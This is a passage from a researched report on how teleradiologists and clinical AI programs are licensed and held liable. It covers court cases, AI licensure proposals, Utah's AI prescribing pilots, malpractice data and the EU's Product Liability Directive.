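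The two doctors sued with J.A., his father and another patient. They argued mainly that the law violated their freedom of speech, because they wanted only to talk to patients in New Jersey. The court agreed that diagnoses and medical advice are speech, and that the law restricts them because of their content. New Jersey replied that the law regulated professional conduct and affected speech only incidentally. The court rejected this because the doctors planned no physical treatment in the state. It also noted that the Supreme Court does not recognise "professional speech" as a category with less protection.

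Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose, and few laws pass. The court declined to apply this test, mainly because of the long history of medical licensing. New York and New Jersey required licences before the American Revolution, when much of a doctor's work was asking questions and giving advice, and by 1898 every state required one. The court also reasoned that licensing does little damage to public debate, because it favours no medical opinion and lets unlicensed people discuss medicine in public as long as they don't diagnose or advise individual patients.

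The early history is weaker support than this suggests. The court acknowledged that states rarely enforced the first licensing laws and repealed most of them in the first half of the 19th century, and it relied more on the unbroken practice since the 1890s.

The court then found that the law would pass even intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test that asks whether a law burdens substantially more speech than necessary. The doctors wanted New Jersey to accept their home states' licences. But by their own account, a New Jersey licence cost $550 and took three months on average, or $700 and a few weeks through the compact, and the court called such burdens "slight". It also held that the law did not discriminate against out-of-state doctors, because a doctor based in New Jersey needs the same licence. The father also claimed a right to direct his son's care, but the court found it too uncertain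 that J.A. would need MacDonald again, since only one of his annual scans had ever made that necessary. It upheld the dismissal of the whole case.

These doctors wanted to practise in one more state, but a teleradiologist may serve hospitals in 30, the number Virtual Radiologic's radiologists covered between them in 2003. At $550 each, 30 licences would cost $16,500. A company that charged $50 a reading would earn that back in 330 readings, about a week's work for one of Nighthawk's radiologists at the time. The wait for licences probably matters more than the fees to a company that needs someone to cover next month's night shifts.

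The case makes one likely argument against licensing AI harder to win, although it did not involve software. A company could argue that its program only produces words and that a state cannot require a licence for words, but in New Jersey, at least, a doctor who only produces words needs a licence. The court's distinction between public discussion and advice to a patient would also be useful for chatbots. A program that explains what eczema is contributes to public discussion, while one that diagnoses a user's rash is advising a patient.

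### What a licence adds to a hospital's vetting

A hospital that withdraws a radiologist's privileges may keep its reasons private, but a licensing board's decisions are usually easier to find. Georgia's board, for example, published its order reinstating Reddy's licence. A board can also investigate, and it gives patients somewhere to complain other than the hospital that chose the radiologist.

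The penalty can also affect the doctor's work for other employers and in other states. Delaware may report any discipline to the national database of practitioners and to every other place where the doctor holds a licence. Without such a report, a radiologist dismissed by one company could start work for another the next week. But other authorities still have to act on the report. Reddy, for example, went on running his company in Georgia after admitting that he let assistants perform procedures in Alabama.

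A licence is much less useful for detecting problems. Reddy, for example, was fully licensed. Boards depend heavily on complaints, and patients can hardly complain about a radiologist they have never heard of, so in practice boards have to rely on the hospital or the company to report its own radiologist.

### Two plans to license AI

Proposals to license AI borrow the stages of a doctor's career. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), Bressman, Shachar and Stern suggested treating generative AI somewhat like a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, whose freedom to act without supervision varies with the task. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a similar plan in April 2026 for AI agents that decide on care "without per-case clinician review", according to a passage quoted in Hodges's *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026). Penn LDI,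 the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, has described both plans.

| Stage | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | Tests of each skill the program will need | At least the median human score on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination, plus any relevant specialty examination |
| Supervised work | A pilot at an accredited health system | A set number of patients, with clinicians reviewing the cases |
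| Scope | Approved functions, patient groups and degree of autonomy | Defined tasks in a particular setting |
| Renewal | Updated tests every year, plus reports on clinical performance | Every one or two years, with continuous monitoring |
| Authority | Ideally a new federal digital board, with roles for the FDA and state medical boards | A new federal office whose certification binds the states |

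In Bergman's example, a rural clinic has lost its doctors. An AI agent that passed the examinations and a supervised period there might receive a licence to take patients' histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician. It would hand over any case that looked serious or fell outside its scope.

The examination is probably the least informative stage. Bergman concludes from Epic's sepsis model that every health system must test a program on its own population. The supervised period does this, but it has to be long enough. If clinicians reviewed 300 patients and found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be about one in 100.

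Supervision also assumes that clinicians can recognise the AI's mistakes. According to *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), Emanuel himself expects human oversight to make some decisions worse as models improve. If he is right, some disagreements counted against a program will be the reviewer's errors. If reviewers accept the AI's judgments too readily (automation bias), the program will look safer than it is.

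A medical board probably could not judge any of this. In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) pointed out that boards know how to license clinicians but may be unable to develop the expertise for AI. They thought some central regulation would still be necessary to assess a model's particular dangers before patients encounter it. Both plans would give that work to a federal body, so 50 boards would not each have to learn to test software, but Congress would have to create the new body first.

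In March 2026, an Idaho lawmaker introduced a bill to create a Board of Autonomous Medical Practice, with 11 members including doctors, nurses, pharmacists and AI experts. The bill was referred to a committee the same day, and FastDemocracy's *H 945* (2026) records no further action. The bill's critics included opponents of new regulation, and Miller (2026), in *House Bill 945*, marked it down for creating another government body.

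Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model law that any state could adopt, has a similar design. It would license the company that runs an AI service, starting with a provisional licence that normally lasts at least two years. Half of the advisory board's eight expert seats could go to people who know technology rather than medicine, which partly addresses the worry about expertise. The deadlines make that worry worse, because if the regulator fails to decide on a complete application within 90 days, or 120 in some cases, the company gets a temporary licence by swearing that it meets the requirements. The regulator would also need two-thirds of the board to support any rule that materially narrowed what licensed AI may do.

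### Utah's experiments with AI prescribing

Utah lets AI take part in prescribing without giving it a licence. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can sign agreements that each temporarily relax state rules for one company. The professional licensing division has to sign too. Doctronic runs the first medical pilot under these agreements and charges $4 for each existing prescription for a chronic condition that its AI renews. The AI is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

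The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to tell users that they are dealing with AI and where to complain. Users must acknowledge this before they continue. The company must also report every month on complaints and on how often its physicians agree with the program.

In the first phase, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, the AI sends the renewal and a physician reviews it soon afterwards. In the third, physicians check only a random sample. Doctronic originally needed 250 renewals in total to qualify for the second phase, but the state now requires 250 for each group of drugs and must also approve the move.

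In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At that rate, they would disagree with about 22 of every 250 renewals. Some disagreements may have been trivial, and the state scores each one for risk. But the physicians worked for Doctronic and were reviewing answers the AI had already given, so the true rate of doubtful renewals could be higher. The state has begun an independent review.

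Utah's medical board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April, 11 of its 14 members asked for an immediate suspension, arguing that each renewal requires a clinical reassessment and that patients could otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that physicians were still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. The power to stop the pilot therefore lay with the officials who had approved it rather than with the doctors who had the medical expertise. The board has since formed a working group that comments on new proposals, which is an improvement, though it still cannot veto them.

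Utah has meanwhile moved on to initial prescriptions. In September 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI prescribes topical treatments for acne. Physicians approve the prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance. For the next 500 patients, the AI prescribes alone and physicians review its decisions daily. After that, they review a weekly sample. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) quotes the law professor Sara Gerke, who points out that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. If Nolla's software is a medical device, it may still need the FDA's permission.

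Every prescription in these pilots carries a physician's name and licence number. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that physicians approve each refill either directly or through a protocol they have set for the AI. In the later phases, therefore, a doctor's name will appear on prescriptions that the doctor has not seen. The Radiology Group got into trouble for something similar. Utah's arrangement is more honest, because the state has agreed to it and the patient knows about the AI, but the pharmacist can learn from the name only who is responsible, not whether a doctor considered the case.

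### What it would mean to suspend a program

When a board suspends a radiologist, colleagues can usually take over the work. If a regulator had suspended Epic's newer sepsis model in August 2025, 731 hospitals would have lost their alerts at once. Hospitals that had cut staff because they relied on a program might not manage without it. A regulator would therefore hesitate to suspend a widely used program, even one with a serious fault, and the company would know this. The Cicero Institute's model act would require companies to plan how patients' care would continue if the service closed. Hospitals need such a plan too, and they could test it by switching the program off for a day.

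Bressman and colleagues also propose milder measures. A regulator could put a program on probation, require extra safeguards or order the developer to correct it. Correction can work better on software than on doctors, because a developer can apply the same correction to every copy, while a board that sends a doctor for retraining cannot be sure the doctor will change. But the corrected program is a new version, so the developer should have to repeat at least the relevant tests before the suspension ends.

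The threat of suspension also makes doctors careful. With software, the threat can influence only the company, and only if the penalty covers more than one product. If the licence covered only the program, a company could withdraw that program and sell nearly the same software under another name. Under the model act, the company holds the licence, so its other services are also at risk. The act also requires a medical director licensed in the state, who has a career to lose. But a large company could easily replace that person, and it would be unfair to punish a medical director for a fault that only the engineers could have found.

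### Whether a licence would reach a hidden component

The strictest requirements in these proposals are for AI that acts on its own, which is also the AI that patients are most likely to know about. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel's licence would not cover a program that drafts reports for a radiologist, because a clinician reviews each case. The model act covers more but makes large exceptions for software that advises professionals. Applied to programs described earlier, its definitions would probably give these results:

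| Program | Would the company need a licence? | Would it have to tell the patient? |
|---|---|---|
| ChestLink, when it reports normal X-rays alone | Yes | Yes, and the patient must acknowledge it |
| Software that drafts a radiologist's reports | Not if the radiologist judges each scan independently | No |
| A triage program for suspected brain bleeds | Only if radiologists rely on it instead of their own judgment | No |
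| Epic's sepsis model | Only if staff rely on it instead of their own judgment | No |
| nH Predict, when it helps to schedule coverage reviews | Perhaps not, since the act excludes most claims processing | No |

For advice on urgent conditions, whether a program needs a licence depends on whether doctors reasonably rely on it as a substitute for their own judgment. The same drafting program might need no licence at a hospital where radiologists study every scan, but need one where they approve drafts in 16 seconds. The company may not know which kind of hospital it is selling to, and the state could find out only by examining the radiologists' work. The test is based on the assumption that doctors with the authority to decide actually decide, so it exempts hidden AI in the cases where that assumption most needs checking.

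The exemption has a precedent in Florida's rule for outside doctors who advise a local professional. But those doctors are licensed elsewhere and another board can discipline them, while an exempt program has no licence anywhere.

Bressman and colleagues' plan would reach further because it would license particular functions, such as interpreting images, even when a clinician supervises. Each hospital could also decide which of those functions to allow and switch the program off if results were poor. The plan is meant for generative AI, however. Rittenberg and colleagues thought existing rules could handle many single-purpose tools, but under those rules, hospitals used Epic's sepsis model for years without FDA authorisation. Cigna's PxDx, which only compared codes with a list, would also fall outside the plan.

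A more basic difficulty is identifying the faulty model when several companies have contributed to one product. Bressman and colleagues want a public database of disciplined models, like the one for practitioners. A hospital that looked up its reporting software would find nothing if the faulty model came from another company under another name. The database would work only if every vendor had to list the models in its product and their versions. Vendors could also be required to tell hospitals within five days about any action against one of those models, just as Arizona gives its registered doctors five days to report restrictions on their licences.

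The model act requires a licensed company to keep a copy of each version of its program for two years, so that investigators can rerun the decision in a particular patient's case. But the requirement does not cover third-party components that the company cannot inspect, and the act gives general-purpose language models as an example. If a service consists of a short set of instructions to such a model, the company would have to keep the instructions but not the model that made the judgment. It could at least record the model's name, version and date. Two years is also too short for some patients, such as Rentsch, who sued Cigna more than five years after the denial.

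States can also regulate hidden AI through the doctor who uses it. According to the American Medical Association, Texas lets practitioners use AI to help with diagnosis if they stay within the scope of their licence and tell their patients. The rule covers even a drafting program with little autonomy, and the medical board already knows how to discipline doctors. But it does not help when the doctor is unaware of the software. For example, an emergency doctor who does not know that a program moved a patient's scan down a remote radiologist's list cannot tell the patient about it.

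### Where software practises

A radiologist reads a scan from one place, but a clinical AI program may have its developer in Berlin, its servers in Ireland and its patients in New Jersey. If regulators followed the EU's approach to doctors, they would first have to decide which of these places counts as the program's home. The company could then move its legal headquarters to the country with the weakest rules, which is far easier than relocating a hospital's radiologists. Licensing by the patient's location avoids this, because that location does not depend on how the company arranges its business.

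It would also stop the answer from changing when a company moves a task between data centres. If Medicare's bar on overseas services applied to software as it does to radiologists, payment could depend on which server was available.

The patient-location rule still causes problems at state borders. Suppose a Doctronic user from Utah asks to renew a prescription while on holiday in Alaska. Utah's agreement relaxes only Utah's rules, and Alaska's exception for follow-up care requires a physician who has already seen the patient in person. If Alaska regarded the AI as practising medicine, the company could be breaking the law there. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* notes that the policy raises such questions for pharmacies and providers working across state lines. Doctronic could avoid the problem by asking users where they are as well as where they live.

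A compact could spare AI companies from repeating the same tests in every state, provided each state could still suspend the licence it had issued. The model act tries to do this by recognising other states' licences, but it puts the burden on the receiving state, which must accept a company in good standing elsewhere unless it finds that the other state's rules are materially less protective or that the company wants broader powers than it has there. Companies would have good reason to apply first in the most lenient state whose licences others would accept. Even if the first state were equally strict, the company would need to test the program on local patients.

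Enforcing the rules against a foreign company would be difficult, as it is with overseas radiologists. Before granting a licence, states could require the company to have an agent who can receive legal papers, as Florida does, and to accept their jurisdiction. They could also forbid their own hospitals to use unlicensed programs, which would reach foreign developers that sell directly to hospitals. If a developer's model is inside another company's product, the hospital would need the vendor's list of components to know whether it was obeying the law.

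## Who is liable when an unseen reading is wrong

A patient harmed by a wrong remote reading usually has to sue for negligence to get compensation, because suspending the radiologist's licence protects only future patients. In the United States, the patient must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably careful professional and caused the injury. The possible defendants include the remote radiologist, the radiologist who signed the final report, the treating doctor, the hospital and the teleradiology company. State law governs most of these claims, so who is liable can depend on where the patient lives.

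### A duty to a patient the radiologist never meets

Courts traditionally held that doctors owed a duty of care only to their own patients. Christine Stanley, a nurse in Arizona, was not a patient of Robert McCarver, the radiologist who read her chest X-ray. A prospective employer wanted to rule out tuberculosis and had hired an X-ray company, which paid McCarver for the reading. He reported a small nodule and a patch of abnormal lung to the company, which forwarded his report to the employer. The employer's policy was to give applicants their results within 72 hours, but apparently no one told Stanley. About ten months later she learned she had lung cancer.

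In *Stanley v. McCarver* (2004), four of the Arizona Supreme Court's five justices held that McCarver owed Stanley a duty of care because he had accepted payment to interpret her X-ray and his training let him see a danger that she could not. The court left a jury to decide whether he should have contacted her directly or whether reporting to the company was enough, given what his contract covered and whether he could have located her. The chief justice dissented, arguing that McCarver had only helped an employer make a hiring decision and had not caused Stanley's cancer. The majority replied that she was suing over the lost chance to treat it, and would still have to prove that an earlier diagnosis would have helped.

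Most teleradiology patients have a stronger claim than Stanley did that the radiologist owes them a duty of care, because a hospital requests the reading for their own treatment. Even advice to another doctor can create a duty to the patient. Horty Springer's *Diggs v. Arizona Cardiologists, Ltd* describes a woman with chest pain who died of a heart attack three hours after an emergency department released her. An Arizona appeals court held that a cardiologist who had advised the emergency doctor, knowing the doctor would rely on the advice, owed the woman a duty of care. A doctor may therefore be liable for informal advice even if it is exempt from CMS's privileging rules.

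Such a duty can be expensive. Osborn Maledon's *Ritchie v. Krasner* (2009) describes a doctor who had agreed to examine a man and report on his condition, without the usual doctor-patient relationship. A jury awarded $5 million and assigned the doctor 28.5% of the fault, which made the doctor's share about $1.4 million. The appeals court upheld the verdict, relying on Stanley's case.

### The other doctors and the hospital

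The radiologist who signs the final report is responsible for reading the images carefully, whatever the night reader wrote. The ACR's ethics committee told Moore and colleagues that radiologists act unethically if they sign a report in a way that falsely suggests they interpreted the images. If both radiologists carelessly missed a bleed, the patient could sue both. If the second radiologist found the bleed but no one acted on the final report, a jury might have to decide, as in Stanley's case, whether sending a report was enough.

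The treating doctor can often defend a decision by pointing to the radiologist's report. Maria Mejia went to a hospital in San Bernardino, California, with severe neck pain. The on-call radiologist reported from an X-ray only that some of the bones had been fused since birth. Relying partly on that report, the emergency doctor diagnosed a twisted neck and sent her home. She later woke up paralysed, and another hospital found that her neck was broken. A jury found the radiologist and his employer negligent but cleared the emergency doctor.

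A trial judge dismissed the hospital from *Mejia v. Community Hospital of San Bernardino* because the radiologist worked for an outside group, but the California Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2002. Under the doctrine of ostensible agency, a hospital can be liable for an independent doctor who appears to work for it. The court said a jury could infer such an agency unless the patient had reason to know that the doctor was independent. A patient who has never heard of the remote radiologist is therefore in a better position to sue the hospital.

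Hospitals have tried to avoid liability by telling patients that their doctors are independent contractors. Horvitz & Levy's *Medical malpractice plaintiff’s ostensible agency theory rebutted by hospital’s independent contractor notice* (2026) describes a 2020 case in which this worked. In *Whitlow v. Rideout Memorial Hospital*, however, a California court let a patient's claim proceed even though the hospital posted signs and required emergency patients to sign a form. A person in severe pain may not take in what the form says. If notices do work, a hospital can tell patients about an outside reader mainly to protect itself from lawsuits.

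Mejia's lawyer, Martin Weniz, later wondered what would have happened if the radiologist had been overseas. He told the Los Angeles Times, in *Borders Fall for These Doctors*, that patients needed "somebody local that's on the line". A hospital that is liable for its remote readers fills that role, and the patient can collect from it without pursuing a doctor in Sydney.

### When a hospital chooses a doctor carelessly

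A hospital can also be liable for its own carelessness in vetting a doctor, which lawyers call negligent credentialing. In 1975 James Johnson had an operation at Misericordia Community Hospital in Milwaukee to remove a pin fragment from his hip. The surgeon, Lester Salinsky, damaged an artery and a nerve, permanently paralysing Johnson's thigh muscles.

Salinsky had applied to the hospital in 1973, stating that no other hospital had ever restricted his privileges, but one had barred him from hip surgery two months earlier. Two other hospitals he listed said he had never worked with them, and he left the questions about malpractice insurance blank. By the time Misericordia approved him, patients had filed seven malpractice suits against him in the local court. The hospital checked nothing, and Salinsky signed the approval of his own appointment.

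The jury assigned 80% of the fault to the hospital and 20% to Salinsky, and set damages at $405,000. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Johnson v. Misericordia Community Hosp* (1981) upheld the verdict, holding that a hospital must use due care in choosing its doctors and is responsible for what a proper check would have revealed. A patient must also prove that the doctor's treatment was negligent, since otherwise the poor vetting did no harm. The Wisconsin State Law Library's *Duty of Hospital* (2024) still lists the case among those related to the state's jury instruction on granting privileges.

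The court drew on a Georgia case in which a hospital remained responsible after leaving the screening to its medical staff. A state licence and recommendations from colleagues were not enough to show that the hospital had chosen carefully. By the same reasoning, a hospital that credentials remote radiologists by proxy could be liable if the teleradiology company vetted them badly. The hospital could reply that federal rules allow it to rely on the company. That would probably be a good defence if the hospital had run its own database checks and found nothing wrong, but a poor one if it had ignored complaints.

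### Insurance for readers abroad

Whether a patient receives compensation often depends on insurance. In the early 2000s, Moore and colleagues found that some insurers refused or limited cover for overseas readings. A Washington State insurer was wary because it did not know who would be liable or how good the readings were. One in Boston said it might require radiologists to reimburse it for what it paid on teleradiology claims, which would have left them with little real cover.

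Within a few years, malpractice cover was much easier to find. In 2006, the insurance broker T. Lloyd Croft wrote in AuntMinnie's *Malpractice insurance for teleradiology* that cover often cost less than $2 a reading. A properly written policy also covered a hospital or local practice that a patient sued solely because the teleradiology company had read the scan. Croft had an interest in making insurance sound attractive, but he also warned that some companies relied on their radiologists' personal policies, which did not protect the company itself.

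Insurers also gained some influence over quality. According to AuntMinnie's *Legal ground rules guide international teleradiology practice*, a sizeable teleradiology practice had to meet or exceed the ACR's standards to get insurance. Health Imaging's *Virtual Radiologic updates 2008 outlook, forms captive insurance company* reported that, by 2008, Virtual Radiologic's claims record was good enough for the company to set up its own insurer.

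Premiums could be low partly because few errors led to payments. At $2 a reading, an insurer would need the premiums from about 170,000 readings to cover a payment of $339,230, the median in a later study of teleradiology claims. Virtual Radiologic's customers reported major errors in 0.14% of readings, or about 240 in 170,000. The figures come from different years, and most of those errors may have done no lasting harm, but the comparison suggests that malpractice claims reveal only a small fraction of serious mistakes.

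### What malpractice claims show about remote reading

*Assessment of Claimant, Clinical, and Financial Characteristics of Teleradiology Medical Malpractice Cases* (Schaffer, Zawi and colleagues, 2024) compared 135 teleradiology claims with 3,474 other radiology claims, all closed between January 2010 and March 2022.

| | Teleradiology claims | Other radiology claims |
|---|---|---|
| Patient died | 35.6% | 19.7% |
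| Communication between providers contributed | 25.9% | 12.6% |
| Claim ended in a payment | 58.5% | 40.8% |
| Median payment | $339,230 | $214,063 |

These figures do not show that remote reading is more dangerous, even though they look bad for teleradiology, because the researchers did not have the number of remote readings. Teleradiology accounted for 3.7% of the claims in the study, so remote radiologists attracted more claims per reading than their colleagues only if they did less than 3.7% of all readings.

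The way cases were selected may also have exaggerated the role of communication. Schaffer and colleagues searched for claims in which coders had listed telemedicine as a contributing factor. If a remote radiologist had simply missed a fracture, a coder could easily have left telemedicine out, and the claim would not have counted as teleradiology.

In *Teleradiology and malpractice* (2026), Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues objected that the study had not matched the two groups by type of scan, time of day or severity of illness. Remote radiologists do much of their work at night, when patients are often very ill. Strokes and related conditions made up 9.6% of diagnoses in the teleradiology claims and 3.6% in the others. Alhasan and colleagues also point to Mayo Clinic research in which radiologists' error rate rose to 3.7% in the early morning. They blame working conditions too, citing a $15.5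 million verdict against a teleradiologist who read two CT scans in five minutes and missed a broken neck.

Alhasan works for a teleradiology company, and Kalyanpur is a co-author. They are right to criticize the comparison, but they have no matched data either, so they cannot show that the patients' condition explains the difference. They also accept that remote radiologists often lack full records and find it harder to talk to the treating doctor.

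The German network study is better evidence on accuracy because the same radiologists wrote both the remote and in-house reports, which needed important corrections about equally often. It did not test whether someone telephoned the emergency doctor in time. Remote radiologists could therefore be as accurate as in-house ones and still have more trouble getting an urgent finding to the right person.

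The payment rate may also be higher because errors are easier to prove. In CRICO's *Teleradiology Risks Elevated*, Sodickson points out that a preliminary read and a final read leave a visible record of any disagreement. An injured patient can use that record as evidence, so a hospital that checks its night readers may face stronger claims than one that does not.

### When the wrong reading comes from a program

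If a program replaces the remote radiologist, the patient loses a potential defendant who has a duty of care and malpractice insurance. The patient can still sue the people and organisations involved with the program, but on different grounds.

| | A remote radiologist makes the error | A program makes the error |
|---|---|---|
| The reader | The radiologist is liable for careless reading | No one can sue the program itself |
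| Signing radiologist | Liable for failing to read the images carefully | The same, even if the program wrote the draft |
| Treating doctor | Can usually rely on a plausible report | The same, but may not know about the program |
| Hospital | Liable for careless vetting, and sometimes for the radiologist's error | Liable for careless choice, maintenance or use of the program |
| Supplier | The teleradiology company may be liable for its radiologist | The vendor may be liable for a defective product or its own carelessness |

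Liability law is much less settled for AI than for teleradiology. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) found only 51 relevant court decisions on physical injuries from software, including cases outside medicine. Courts generally did not distinguish AI from older programs.

One of the cases concerned a heart-screening program that gave a normal result for a young adult whose relatives had been born with heart defects. Within weeks, the patient was dead. The court let the claim against the physicians go to trial, on the argument that they should have questioned the result or reached the right one themselves. But it dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, because the developer was not a health care provider under state law and its licence agreement, to which the patient was not a party, gave physicians the final decision.

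Courts have been reluctant to apply product liability law to software because it is not a physical object. Where they do apply it, most states require the patient to show that a safer design was reasonably possible. The patient must explain how and why the program went wrong, not just show that its answer was wrong, and this is a serious obstacle with AI. Suppose a program catches 90% of brain bleeds, as its vendor promised, but misses one that a careful radiologist would have seen. A jury can judge a radiologist who missed it on that scan alone, but the vendor can say the program worked as designed.

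FDA approval sometimes protects the vendor from liability too. Federal law blocks many state claims over devices that have passed the agency's strictest review, but far fewer over devices cleared because they resemble an existing product. Radiology AI is usually cleared the second way.

Makers of drugs and medical devices can also usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, a "learned intermediary" who weighs the risks for the patient. This makes sense for a drug that the doctor has chosen to prescribe, but much less sense if a vendor sends its warnings to a hospital's purchasing department and the emergency doctor has never heard of the program. A patient could argue that the vendor had not warned any intermediary who could use the information, though a court might decide that the hospital should have passed it on.

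A claim against the hospital may be easier to win than one against the vendor. Mello and Guha describe a negligence suit against a hospital accused of failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. A similar claim might succeed against a hospital that kept using Epic's original sepsis model after the better version came out. The patient would have to prove that the new version would have raised the alarm in time and that staff would have acted on it. An expert might be able to compare the two versions by running both on the patient's data, which the record system stores.

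### How jurors judge a radiologist who overruled AI

The radiologist who signs the report is still an obvious defendant, and an AI program's output can be used as evidence against them. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge hypothetical lawsuits over a missed brain bleed and a missed chest abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the results for the brain bleed.

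| What the mock jurors were told | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and a stated share of its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed, but the radiologist did not | Nearly 75% |

The gap between the first two rows is small enough to be due to chance. But missing a bleed that AI had found clearly made the radiologist look worse. Bernstein thinks people may assume AI is always right, which would explain why learning its error rate made them more forgiving.

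In a second experiment, reported in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the team asked 282 people about a stroke patient who received a blood thinner after a radiologist wrongly ruled out a bleed that AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (75%) thought the radiologist had failed in their duty. When the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result, 74 of 140 (53%) thought so, close to the rate in the first experiment when no AI was used.

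The patient was no better off in the second version, because the radiologist missed the bleed twice. The participants seem to have given the radiologist credit for an independent first look. In a real trial, though, the radiologist would need a time-stamped first impression to prove it happened.

The participants answered questions online and did not hear expert witnesses or deliberate as real jurors would, so the percentages may not predict trial results well. They still suggest a worrying incentive. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that the cost of disagreeing with AI is "too high", because a disagreement that proves mistaken counts against the radiologist. A radiologist who thinks a flag is false may order another scan anyway, putting the patient through unnecessary tests.

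The experiments also assume that the jury learns what the AI found. But a radiologist who overruled a correct flag would be better off if the system had never stored it, and a vendor whose program missed a bleed would also benefit if the result were not kept. Hospitals should therefore set a retention period for AI results before any case arises.

### Contracts that move the cost to the hospital

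Developers and hospitals can agree in advance who will pay when a patient sues. Mello and Guha recommend that the developer pay for errors in a model's output and the hospital for misuse or poor deployment. In 2024, they thought hospitals could insist on such terms because many developers were competing for their business.

The division is hard to apply. Suppose Epic's sepsis model gives a dying patient a score of 20, but the hospital has set its alert threshold at 25, so no alert is sent. The hospital could blame the model for the low score, and Epic could blame the hospital for not choosing a lower threshold, such as 14. Michigan would have needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases. A useful contract would have to specify who tests the threshold and how often.

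Many software contracts favour the vendor. In 2009 the researchers Ross Koppel and David Kreda criticised "hold harmless" clauses in contracts for medical record systems. These clauses left hospitals and clinicians to bear the cost even when the software was at fault. A cap on liability has a similar effect. If a contract limits the vendor's share to one year's fees of $100,000 and the hospital owes a patient $1 million, the hospital bears the other $900,000.

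The hospital may then try to pass the cost on. AuntMinnie's *The Profit Center* describes how hospitals have used indemnity clauses to make radiology groups pay for the hospital's own wrongdoing. A radiologist could have to pay for a fault in a program that the hospital chose and the vendor built. The radiologist would then have a reason to check drafts carefully, but the vendor would have less reason to fix the fault.

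An indemnity also protects a hospital only if the company that gave it can pay. A small AI company may not be able to pay a multimillion-dollar judgment, so hospitals should follow Mello and Guha's advice and require AI companies to carry a minimum level of insurance. AI insurers could then demand regular testing, as malpractice insurers once demanded quality control from teleradiology companies.

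### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union has removed several obstacles that American patients face. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while older products remain under the 1985 rules. The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient who proves that a defect caused an injury need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects introduced by their updates, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

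Patients also get help proving their claims. Once a patient presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose what it knows, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

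The heart-screening case might have gone differently under these rules. A manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person, and a doctor's carelessness does not reduce what it owes the patient. If the fault lies in a component, such as another company's model, the patient may be able to sue both the component's maker and the manufacturer of the finished product. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can sue the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative, which avoids much of the difficulty of suing an overseas radiologist.

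A remote radiologist's reading is a service rather than a product, so the patient still has to rely on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. In Europe, it may therefore become easier to win compensation for a program's error than for a radiologist's. In the United States, compensation for a program's error is usually the harder of the two to win.

The directive leaves open whether an ordinary miss is a defect. A product must be as safe as people are entitled to expect, and a program that misses some bleeds within its stated error rate may meet that standard. The directive covers only certain harms, mainly death, injury, and damage to property or data. A patient whose insurer wrongly refused to pay for a blood test could not use the directive to recover the bill.

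### What the patient has to find out first

None of these rules helps a patient who does not know that software was involved. Suppose the woman with the brain bleed is left disabled because a triage program moved her scan down the list and the radiologist opened it 72 minutes late, but the report in her medical record is correct.

Radiology errors are usually easier to prove than a delay like this one. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes a study of almost 400,000 malpractice cases, in which 71.3% of radiology claims involved a diagnostic error, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. The researchers suggested that images make strong evidence because experts can re-examine them years later. But the woman's images would show only that the radiologist read them correctly. To explain the delay, she needs a record of when her scan arrived, where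 the program ranked it and which scans the radiologist opened first.

To sue the vendor, she would then have to identify the program and the version in use that night. She would also have to show that the ranking caused the delay and that earlier treatment would have prevented her disability. In most US states, she would need a software expert to identify a defect and propose a safer design. Each step makes the case more expensive, and a lawyer who is paid only if the patient wins may decline it.

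She could start by suing the hospital over the delay, without knowing about the software. Once a lawsuit is under way, American courts can order a hospital to hand over internal records, and her lawyer could ask for the audit log and the names of any programs that handled the scan. But she would first need some reason to think that a busy night did not fully explain the delay. Some states also require an expert's opinion near the start of a malpractice case, before she could get those records.

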